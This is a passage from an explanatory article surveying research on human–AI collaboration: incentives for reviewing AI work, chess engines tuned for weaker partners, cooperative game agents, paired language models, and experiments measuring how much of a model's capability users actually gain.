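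Qi and Wang derived these results from theory and did not test them on people. The results also depend on how much damage a failure does. In the model, a failed project earns nothing but does no damage, so at a success rate of 50% the best policy is to hand over unreviewed work that fails half the time. If each failure did as much damage as one of the accountant's wrong invoices, review would stay worthwhile for much better AIs, and overestimating those AIs could also do harm.

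Firms that pay for the AI on every project have an extra reason to worry about workers overestimating it. Workers who skip review start more projects, which raises the firm's AI costs, so whenever output falls with scale, profit falls faster. Qi and Wang suggest charging workers part of the AI's cost or giving them accurate information about how it performs on their own tasks. But correcting workers who slightly underestimate the AI can reduce profit, because the firm wants more review than workers choose to do.

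### Paying people to stay vigilant

If workers check less than their employer wants, the employer can pay them for accuracy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have shown that these incentives become more expensive as the AI gets more reliable, a problem they call the human–AI contracting paradox.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the employer can see whether the final answer is right, but not how much effort the worker put in. To illustrate, suppose that a worker who puts in effort e catches a fraction e of the AI's errors, and that this effort costs the worker e² dollars per task. The employer pays R dollars for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong with probability p, extra effort earns the worker Rp dollars per unit and costs 2e, so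 the worker stops where Rp = 2e. Getting the worker to catch half of the errors (e = 0.5) therefore requires R = 1/p, which is $10 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%, although the effort costs the worker only 25 cents per task in each case.

Almost all of this money rewards the worker for answers that the AI got right. More complicated rules based on accuracy don't avoid the problem completely. Yin, Su and Li prove that under any rule that pays more for more correct answers, the payment must grow without limit as errors become rarer. But the minimum they derive grows far more slowly than the cost of a fixed payment per correct answer. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the minimum triples when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the cost of the fixed payment rises about a hundredfold. The cheapest workable rule may cost more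 than this minimum.

The result also depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, fining a worker $100 for each missed error would create the same incentive as paying $100 for each correct answer. A worker who catches half of the errors would pay an average of only 50 cents in fines per task. Few people would risk a $100 fine on a task that pays about a dollar, but professionals face a somewhat similar risk when a court or regulator can punish them. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* faced that risk and still didn't check the AI's output.

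Yin, Su and Li's own solution is for the employer to make the AI give wrong answers on a small share of tasks with known answers, and pay the worker a bonus for each one corrected. In the same example, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a $20 bonus gets the worker to catch half the errors. The bonuses cost an average of 50 cents per task, however rare the AI's real errors are. The planted errors have to look like real ones, since workers who can recognise them will save their effort for those. Yin, Su and Li suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, if the employer has enough of them.

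Employers can also do without constant checking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they can delay introducing better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An AI whose errors are predictable is a more attractive option. Suppose the accountant's AI is wrong on 2% of invoices, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them, such as those in foreign currencies. The AI is then wrong on 20% of those invoices, so checking one of them is worth $32. Checking only those invoices would lower the average total cost per invoice from $4.00 to $1.30.

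### Why a supervisor may never learn who is better

To decide how much to check an AI's work, people need some idea of how often it is wrong. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows that a supervisor may never get a reliable estimate. It models someone who oversees a machine's decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform biopsies. Because the stakes are high, the doctor focuses on making the best choice for each patient.

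The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only after acting, in this case by performing the biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. If the machine recommends a biopsy and the doctor overrules it, nobody examines the tissue, and the doctor doesn't learn whether the machine was right. The same happens when the machine recommends against a biopsy and the doctor agrees.

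Under some conditions, the doctor in the model never settles on whether to follow the machine, and regularly overrules it without ignoring it completely. The doctor may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. Overruling a better machine is therefore not always a sign of mistrust. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where de Véricourt and Gurkan work, explains that the setting itself can keep people from learning whether the machine is better than they are. Real doctors have somewhat better information than the one in the model, because missed cancers are often discovered later.

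People who stop checking an AI have a similar problem. The accountant who accepts invoices unchecked learns about an error only if a customer complains, and won't notice if an update makes the AI worse. Checking a random 1 in 50 invoices would cost only 10 cents per invoice, but the accountant would learn slowly. If the AI's error rate is 2% and checks catch 80% of errors, the accountant would find about one error for every 3,100 invoices the AI processes.

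## Taking turns with a much stronger partner in games

In most experiments so far, the AI's advice on one case had no effect on the next. Chess is different because every move changes the position the next player faces. If a strong and a weak player take turns on the same side, the strong player can make an excellent move and still leave the weak one in a position they can't handle.

Suppose an engine has to choose between two moves, and a coin toss will decide whether the engine or its weaker partner plays their side's next one. The sharp move gives a 90% chance of winning, but only one follow-up works. The partner finds it 30% of the time, and otherwise the chance drops to 20%. The quiet move gives a 75% chance, and the partner keeps it there nine times out of ten and otherwise lets it fall to 50%. With these invented numbers, the chances of winning are:

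| Engine's move | If the engine plays next | If the partner plays next | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 41% | 66% |
| Quiet | 75% | 73% | 74% |

A conventional engine picks the sharp move because it evaluates positions as if it were going to play every later move itself. The pair would do better with the quiet move, but the sharp move would be better if the partner found the follow-up more than about 54% of the time. The best move therefore depends on who has to continue from it. Skill compatibility is a strong player's ability to act so that a weaker partner can continue well. It differs from strength because a stronger engine may just find more sharp moves, in which case the pair gains little.

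### Chess engines built for a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured skill compatibility with teams of chess engines. The standard strong player was Leela, an open-source version of the AlphaZero chess program. Even with its search limited, it played at a rating of about 3050, beyond the best humans. The weak player was Maia 1100, an engine trained to imitate people using games by players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about a fifth of the players there.

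The teams took two forms. In the tag team, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong or weak engine played it, and the two couldn't consult each other. In "hand and brain", a format people also play for fun, the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine chose a move for a piece of that type.

Hamade and colleagues built three strong partners that take Maia into account:

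- The tree agent looks ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions, so it plans around the moves Maia would probably play.
- The expector does roughly the calculation in the example above. In the tag team, it simulates every combination of strong and weak players for the next two moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
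- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each of them then teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. Both sides had the same weak player, so any difference in results came from the strong ones. The scores count a draw as half a win:

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
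| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(The last column uses the tag-team versions of the expector and the attuned agent.)

All three compatible partners' teams beat Leela's, though the partners themselves lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. By the usual rating formula, the expector was about 315 points weaker than Leela when playing alone, but its team was about 120 points stronger than Leela's. A second Maia did very badly in the same role (last row), so Maia does not simply need a partner more like itself.

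The hand-and-brain games also show that a much stronger partner may improve a team's results only slightly. Maia playing alone scored 40% against a team in which Leela chose the piece and Maia chose the move, so the superhuman engine's help was worth only about 70 rating points. On about a fifth of the moves, Leela's choice of piece led Maia to switch to the move Leela had selected, which was usually a clear improvement. On another fifth, Maia had to move a piece it would not have chosen, and made a different move with it than the one Leela had selected. Those moves were worse on average than the ones Maia would have made alone.

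### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues calculated how many percentage points of winning chances each move lost. In the tag-team games, the expector lost 1.37 points per move and Leela lost 1.16, but the expector's Maia lost 3.37 and Leela's Maia lost 4.21. The expector's extra loss of 0.21 points per move was small compared with the 0.84-point difference between the two Maias.

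The expector widened this difference in two ways. It helped its own Maia by leaving it easier positions to play, and it tricked the other team's Maia by setting problems that a weak player tends to get wrong. A version that could only trick scored 62.5% and one that could only help scored 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the full expector.

Most people who work with an AI don't have a weak opponent to trick, so 57.0% is a better guide than 66.5% to what skill compatibility might offer them. The other two agents relied even less on improving their partner's next move. The attuned agent had no measurable effect on that move. The tree agent was the best brain in hand and brain, even though Maia played slightly worse moves with the pieces it chose than with pieces Maia would have chosen itself. It won largely because its team's moves led the opponents into bigger mistakes. Both agents also helped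 indirectly in tag-team games, by steering toward positions where their own Maia lost less ground many moves later.

### Partners the engine was not built for

The expector needs a model of the weak player, and Hamade and colleagues tested what happens when that model is wrong. They used Maia 1900, which imitates much better players, and a heavily weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional engine, which they adjusted to be as strong as Maia 1100. The table shows the expector's tag-team scores against Leela's team:

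| Expector built for | With Maia 1100 | With Maia 1900 | With weakened Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |
| Maia 1900 | 55.0% | 65.5% | not reported |
| Weakened Stockfish | 43.5% | not reported | 55.0% |

The expector kept some of its advantage with a partner of a different strength but similar style. It did worse than Leela, which doesn't adjust to its partner, when the partner had the same strength but a different style. An engine that adjusts to its partner based only on rating could therefore do worse than one that doesn't adjust.

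Overestimating the partner was safer than underestimating it. All three agents built for Maia 1900 scored above 50% with Maia 1100, but the tree agent built for Maia 1100 scored only 41.5% with Maia 1900. The researchers suspect that this agent played bad moves to set traps, and that the better player didn't fall for them.

Individual players differ from the average player at their level. Hamade and colleagues therefore used 23 engines that each imitated a particular Lichess player, and gave the expector only the general Maia model closest to that player's rating. The expector's median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23 partners. For two other players, replacing the general model with a model of the individual raised the expector's score from 57% to 68% and from 53% to 66.5%. Most of the benefit with these two thus came from modelling the particular partner, which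 would require many of that person's games.

No humans played in any of these matches. Maia imitates people's moves, but it doesn't get frustrated with its partner or learn what that partner is trying to do. Later studies included human players but didn't settle whether a compatible engine would help them. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) examined how people switch roles when they play hand and brain with Maia. Players chose between the two roles during the game, and Maia's rating was fixed at 1500. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced an engine that adjusts to the person it plays. Against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 points on average. The engine played as an opponent, though, and might not make a good teammate.

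### Human–engine teams since 1998

People have also teamed up with engines in real competitions, usually by consulting an engine and then choosing the move themselves. Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time, played the first well-known match of this kind against Veselin Topalov in 1998. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With a computer each, they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games are too few to establish that, but the result is what one would expect if an engine helps the weaker player more.

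In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and engines enter in any combination. Two American amateurs using three computers won, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay that Hydra, a supercomputer which also entered, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Hydra easily beat the British grandmaster Michael Adams in a match shortly after the tournament, so people were apparently still adding something to machines that could already beat them. But the teams differed in hardware, software and preparation, so the tournament didn't isolate what the people contributed.

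Engines have improved enormously since then. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, note that today's best engines far exceed Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. Such engines make very few errors, so a person who overrides one is more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one.

Skill at managing engines may still matter when skill at chess no longer does. Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch (2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary tournaments, human–engine tournaments and tournaments between engines. Some people consistently did better than others with engines, but their success was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their skill at ordinary chess. They seem to have contributed instead by choosing, setting up and questioning the engines. These differences are weak evidence that people improve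 the moves, because a better-configured engine can produce them without any human judgement during the game.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, is the obvious place to look for a human contribution today. But most top-level games now end in draws, which could mean that people add nothing or that both sides play too well for either to win, however much a person contributes.

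A fair test would give the same engine the same computer and thinking time, with and without a person. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and list human–AI collaboration among the less explored topics. They also warn that an improvement in a person's play doesn't establish synergy. The best evidence that people can improve on a strong engine is therefore about two decades old, and concerns much weaker engines. (What players learn from engines is a separate question.)

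### Overcooked and partners that expect perfection

A person in a human–engine team can reject any move the engine suggests, but in a cooperative video game the AI acts on its own and the person has to cope with whatever it does.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why an AI that beats people at competitive games can still be a bad partner. Developers often train such systems through self-play, in which the AI plays against copies of itself, so it learns to choose moves as if the other player were equally good. This assumption is safe in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistakes only help the AI. In one of the paper's examples, an AI that expects 3 points gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the AI aims for an outcome worth 8 points that requires its partner's help, but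 the partner makes a mistake and the two get 1 point.

They tested this with a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players in a small kitchen put onions in pots and serve the soup. Two of their agents had trained only with other AIs. A third had trained with a simple model of human play, which the researchers had built from about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They paired each of 60 online workers with one of the three agents in five kitchens.

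Pairs with the human-trained agent scored significantly higher overall than pairs with either of the others. They were ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. In some cases they also did better than two people playing together. The self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction and kept bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, the agent waited at one pot while the person filled the other.

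The difference was smaller with real people than in simulations, probably because people learned how their partner behaved and worked around it. So the weaker partner did much of the adapting. The researchers also found it hard to train an agent for every kitchen, and their model of human play was poor in two of them.

Games like this need two players, so researchers often can't score the AI alone or measure synergy exactly. They instead use the score an agent gets with a copy of itself. This shows what the agent can do with an ideal partner, which is a high standard for a person.

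A partner who is good at the game may still have the wrong goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* agent whose partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored this, added onions and ruined the order. Its training had covered partners of varying skill but not varying preferences.

More varied training can produce much better partners. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. They scored higher on average with one of the agents, CoMeDi, than people did with an expert human partner. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen.

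### Hanabi, where scores and preferences differ

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that depends even more on mutual understanding. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. They try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning, which works only if both partners interpret it the same way.

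Bots that train with copies of themselves can invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention bots that learned to use a hint about red or yellow cards to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which nobody else would guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), pairs of learning agents from separate training runs scored little more than zero, so the problem isn't only that people are less skilled than bots.

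Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained a bot to avoid codes that depend on arbitrary choices such as which colour to use. They had people play one game with it and one with a self-play bot. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average for pairs of people on a Hanabi website, which allows a rough comparison:

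| Pair | Average score (out of 25) |
|---|---|
| Self-play bot with a copy of itself | 24.0 |
| Self-play bot with a person | 9.2 |
| Other-Play bot with a person | 15.8 |
| Two people online | 17 |

People did far worse with the self-play bot than pairs of people usually do, although the bot was nearly perfect with its own copy. This is the clearest case here of collaboration breaking down, meaning that people do worse with the AI than without it. The comparison is rough, because regular users of a Hanabi website may be better players than the people in the experiment. But the failure is avoidable, because Other-Play, which used the same bot design, was just as strong with its own copies and scored more than six points higher with people, without learning from any human games.

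People can prefer one partner to another even when they score similarly with both. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with Other-Play, a learned bot, and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. Scores with the two bots did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but participants preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, understanding and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they felt negatively about the learned bot even when the team scored well.

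The two bots get similar scores with copies of themselves (about 24 and 23), so people weren't rejecting the learned bot because it was much stronger. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment by some of the same researchers, suggests that people also don't dislike partners simply for having learned the game without them. In it, 241 people each played with two of eight bots. Some of the highest ratings went to learned bots that had trained to act on the actual state of the game instead of private conventions. One of these also scored highest of all eight when playing with copies of itself.

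The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated a bot (0.35, or 0.20 without a bot that moved at random). People reacted strongly to moves that looked stupid. In 43% of the cases where they marked a bot's decision to play a card as questionable, the information available to the bot already showed that the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare when the bots played with each other. The researchers note that a brilliant move can also look like a blunder to someone who can't see far enough ahead. If people then stop trusting their partner, a very strong bot may have to avoid some good moves, or explain them first.

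### When AI agents work in pairs

Most people now use AI through conversation, where the partners also take turns. Conversation gives a strong partner more ways to make itself understood than a chess move or a Hanabi hint does. But *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often make poor use of this advantage when they work with each other.

In one study, researchers gave 32 models small mazes to solve. A model working alone received two partial maps that together showed the whole maze. In pairs, two copies of the model each received one of the maps and had to agree on every step. The score was roughly the share of the route completed, with 1 for reaching the goal. Almost all of the models did worse in pairs than alone, including many that were nearly perfect alone. Sometimes the cause was simply that one copy gave coordinates with the row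 first and the other read them with the column first.

In pairs of unequal models, the score depended on which model sent the first message. OpenAI's o3 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing parts. When the weaker model opened with a vaguer message, o3 tended to copy its style and plan only one step at a time. In either order, the pair did worse than two copies of o3.

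The researchers then replaced one model with another partway through the conversation. Weaker models scored considerably higher when o3 wrote only the opening message. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the weaker models had been talking. o3 mainly helped by making the next step clear, which is an ordinary form of skill compatibility.

Stronger models didn't always work better with others. Grok-3-mini kept much of its performance with weaker partners because it disputed their wrong moves and checked where the misunderstanding was. Some pairs, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did worse together than either model did with a copy of itself.

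Newer models have since overtaken these and may handle such conversations better. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the effect of order has lessons for people, who usually send the first message to an AI, but they didn't test this. A person who starts with a vague request may know much more about the problem than a weak model does, and may notice sooner that the AI has misunderstood.

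## What the same users gain from a stronger language model

A company that switches to a better language model can look up how much higher the new model scores on tests, but not how much of that improvement its staff will get. A user may leave something important out of a request, and the model may answer without asking for it. Even a correct answer doesn't help if the user misreads it or decides not to use it.

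One way to measure the loss is to divide the improvement in joint performance by the improvement in the AI's performance when it works alone. If a new model scores 20 points higher than the old one by itself, and people score 5 points higher with it, the joint score has risen by a quarter as much as the AI's own. In the averaging model from the second section, this share would be 1 − w, because people keep their own answers equally often whichever AI they have.

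### The same questions with a strong and a weak model

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, into conversations. They recruited 650 online workers, who each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. Some participants could go straight to the chatbot, while others had to answer by themselves first. The researchers also gave each model the full questions and let it answer in its own words.

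The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with "together" covering the participants who went straight to the chatbot:

| Subject | Users alone | GPT-4o alone | Together | Users alone | Llama alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
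| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |
| Average | 55 | 85 | 75 | 58 | 61 | 67 |

(The "users alone" columns differ because different people used each model.)

According to Chang and colleagues, GPT-4o was 25 points ahead of Llama when the models worked alone. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who answered before consulting it, which is about a third and a fifth of the original lead.

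Part of the reason is that people did surprisingly well with Llama. GPT-4o's users scored about 10 points below the model itself, which corresponds to a w of 0.32. With the same w, Llama's users would have scored 60%, and switching to GPT-4o would have raised scores by 15 points. Llama's users actually scored 67%, so the switch raised scores by less, because people had already made up for some of Llama's weaknesses.

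On average, people using Llama scored higher than either they or Llama did alone. However, they would have done equally well by always using the better partner in each subject, relying on themselves for moral scenarios and on Llama for everything else. With GPT-4o, the same rule would have given 85%, 10 points more than its users scored.

### Where conversations lose the answer

To find out what went wrong, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model got right in all 50 attempts alone but that a user got wrong with its help. A separate copy of GPT-4o classified these conversations:

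| What the model told the user | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

With GPT-4o, users ignored or misread a correct answer in only about a third of these failures. More often, the model never gave a correct answer. In 69% of these GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the Llama ones, the wording of the user's first real message was not close to that of the test question. Many users asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a maths problem.

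The researchers prevented participants from copying and pasting the question, partly because people with a question of their own usually have no text to paste. That is reasonable for a question in someone's head, but a programmer with an error message or a lawyer with a contract can paste the whole text. Less information may therefore be lost at this step in the workplace than in the experiment.

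A model can also make up for an incomplete request by asking for what is missing. Tests such as MMLU don't measure this ability, because their questions always contain everything the model needs.

Conversation sometimes helped the model too. Chang and colleagues examined the opposite cases, where a model alone was right less than 10% of the time but the user answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the user the correct answer. In about 10%, it started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the correct one later. Some of the other successes were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice.

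The chatbots were still useful overall. People who answered before using a chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

People can lose even more when they have to describe a problem they don't understand. In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in 2025, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios, then said what condition the patient might have and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively, which was no better than the control group.

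The model mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations. So about half of the loss came before the user had to decide anything, often because people described only some of the symptoms. The rest came afterwards, because the models tended to suggest several conditions and users didn't reliably pick the right one.

This is close to a failure in both senses, but the control group could use a search engine, so the trial doesn't show how people would have done without help.

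### Working with an AI as a separate skill

Some people get more out of the same model than others, and this may not be because they know more about the subject. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed benchmark results from 667 people who had solved reasoning questions alone and with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. The data probably come from Chang and colleagues, since the models and subjects match.

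Comparing people by their raw scores would be unfair to those who happened to get harder questions. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, which places people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In the model that Riedl and Weidmann adapt, a person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Their version estimates two abilities for each person, one for answering questions alone and one for answering them with an AI.

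They estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 points and Llama by 23. The 6-point difference between the models is in line with the raw results, but both gains are larger than those in the first table. This may be because the gain in the formula depends on how hard the question is. For example, raising someone's chance of solving a question from 50% to 79% is equivalent to adding 1.3 to their ability. On an easier question that they would solve 90% of the time alone, the same addition raises their chance only to 97%.

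Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are augmentation, because the comparison is with people working alone. Whether there was also synergy depends on the answer format used to test the models alone. A Northeastern University article reports that GPT-4o alone got 71% of the questions right and Llama alone got 39%. These figures match Chang and colleagues' results when the models had to answer with a single letter. When the models could answer in their own words, the averages across all 396 questions were about 87% for GPT-4o and 64% for Llama. On elementary maths, Llama's score rose from 43% to 88%, presumably because it could work through the problem before answering.

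On the same questions, people with GPT-4o scored about 78%. This is a synergy of +7 points by the single-letter test and −9 points by the free-text test. The free-text test is the fairer comparison because the chatbot in the experiment could write replies of any length.

A test score may also come from a different version of the product than the one people use. Developers usually test models through an API, which lets other software use a model, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that a chatbot will do equally well.

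Riedl and Weidmann's more novel finding is that people with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, did better when working with an AI but not when working alone. This fits the failures in the conversations above, because someone who considers what the model hasn't been told is more likely to mention the number or symptom it needs.

A person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the model's responses varied with it. The result is therefore less likely to reflect only lasting differences between people, such as education. But this doesn't establish that perspective-taking was the cause, because people may explain a question more carefully when they already understand it better. An experiment that taught perspective-taking to a random half of users would provide better evidence.

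The estimates for individuals are probably imprecise. If the data are from Chang and colleagues, many participants answered only three questions without AI, which is too few to measure one person's ability. The estimates can still reveal patterns across hundreds of people, but they would not be a sound basis for choosing which employee works with an AI.

It is also unclear whether giving the model a better theory of mind would have the same effect. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026), researchers further trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on theory-of-mind puzzles. In their tests on Chang and colleagues' data, the retrained model did not differ detectably from the original (p = 0.44). Solving such puzzles, for example by working out where a person thinks an object is, may have little to do with noticing what a user has left out.

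### Professionals with models of different sizes

Two models are too few to show how users' results change as AI improves. Ali Merali tested 13 models in each of two experiments and compared users' results with the amount of computation used to train each model (its training compute). Models with more training compute are generally more capable.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Some worked without AI, and the rest each had one of 13 models, the largest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Access to any of the models cut the average time from ten minutes to about seven. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71 on a seven-point scale, but this difference could be due to chance.

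Larger models helped more with both speed and quality, but Merali estimates that a model with a hundredth of the largest one's compute would provide 55% of its benefit, and one with a tenth would provide 73%.

Merali (2025), in a second paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave longer tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They averaged about 26 minutes per task and earned $15, plus another $15 if an experienced professional gave their work at least 5 out of 7. For the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also had answers from the models alone graded. The table compares the effects of a tenfold increase in training compute:

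| Measure | Translators (2024) | Consultants, analysts and managers (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Time with AI | −12.3% (p = 0.001) | −6% (p = 0.31) |
| Grade with AI | +0.25 (p < 0.001) | −0.03 (p = 0.85) |
| Grade of the AI alone | not reported | +0.51 (p < 0.01) |

In the 2025 experiment, people's grades did not improve with larger models. On the analysis and writing tasks, people averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.3 with a model of any size. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, so people who used them did better than the models did. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, but people who used them still averaged about 4.3.

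The estimate is precise enough to rule out that users got most of the extra quality. A 95% interval for the change in their grades runs from about −0.33 to +0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute, so they probably got no more than about half of the models' improvement of 0.51. (The estimate for the models alone is itself uncertain, as it comes from 109 answers by 11 models.)

Merali suggests that people stop working once the result seems good enough, but it seems more likely that they didn't recognise how good the AI's work was. A grade of 5 would have doubled their pay with a $15 bonus, which they gave up if they settled for a 4. With the strongest models, the AI's own answer would often have earned a 5.

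Merali also concludes that people made the best models' output worse. But the experiment compared participants' work with answers that Merali had collected from the models separately, without checking what the models had told each participant. If participants described only part of the task to the model, as many did in Chang and colleagues' experiment, they may never have received an answer that deserved a 6.

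This could also explain why the translators did gain from better models. A translator can paste in the whole text, which contains most of what the model needs, and then compare the translation with the original line by line. A consultant has to explain to the model what the client wants, and may find it hard to tell a good recommendation from a plausible one. The two experiments also used different models and participants, so this explanation is still a guess.

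### How much time a better model saves

Merali's 2025 experiment is less informative about speed than its headline figures suggest. Merali reports in the abstract that each year of model progress reduced task time by 8%. This estimate compares people's times with the release dates of their models, and treats people with no AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The 8% therefore includes some of the benefit of having any AI. The estimate based on compute uses only people who had an AI, and is compatible with each tenfold increase in compute reducing task time by as much as 16% or increasing it by as much as 6%.

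Merali also reports that access to an AI raised earnings per minute by 81%, not counting bonuses. That figure is the gain divided by $0.69, an adjusted baseline from the statistical model. People actually earned an average of $0.98 per minute without AI and $1.47 with it, an increase of 50%.

Even this overstates how much time the AI saved. The average time per task fell only from about 27 minutes to 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Average earnings per minute can rise much more than that if a few people finish very quickly. For example, if two people each earn $15 for 25 minutes of work, their average is $0.60 per minute. If one instead takes 5 minutes and the other 45, their average rises to $1.67, although their total time is the same.

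### Multi-step work

Some of the tasks in the 2025 experiment required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. On these, which Merali calls agentic tasks, having an AI helped much less:

| Effect of having any AI | Analysis and writing | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grade (out of 7) | +0.82 | +0.27 |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | +$1.58 | +$0.34 |

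The difference in earnings is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.043), but the difference in grades could be (p = 0.11).

However, this doesn't show that a stronger model adds less on multi-step tasks than on others. Merali's evidence for that claim again comes from release dates, and it treats people without AI as the starting point. Among people who had an AI, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a time saving of 6.5% on multi-step tasks and 5.4% on the rest, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Qi and Wang drew from it in their discussion of agents.

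The participants also had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools, so they had to do the steps in other software themselves. An agent that can open the spreadsheet and make the chart would remove much of that work. The result is therefore better evidence about people copying text between a chatbot and a spreadsheet than about people supervising AI agents.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* reports on 1,482 sessions in which AI agents shared a workspace with simulated human colleagues to do data-analysis tasks. Adding a colleague with relevant knowledge could make the result worse if the team had no organised way to combine what its members knew.

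### Is the shortfall shrinking?

None of these experiments seems to have been repeated with a 2026 model, so nobody can say with confidence how much of today's AI capability reaches users. But the results by difficulty in the ChatBench experiment give some idea of what to expect. The table shows how far the people who went straight to GPT-4o fell short of the model's own score, leaving out moral scenarios, where they did not fall short:

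| Subject | Capability gap | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 21 points | 7 points | 33% |
| High-school maths | 44 points | 15 points | 34% |
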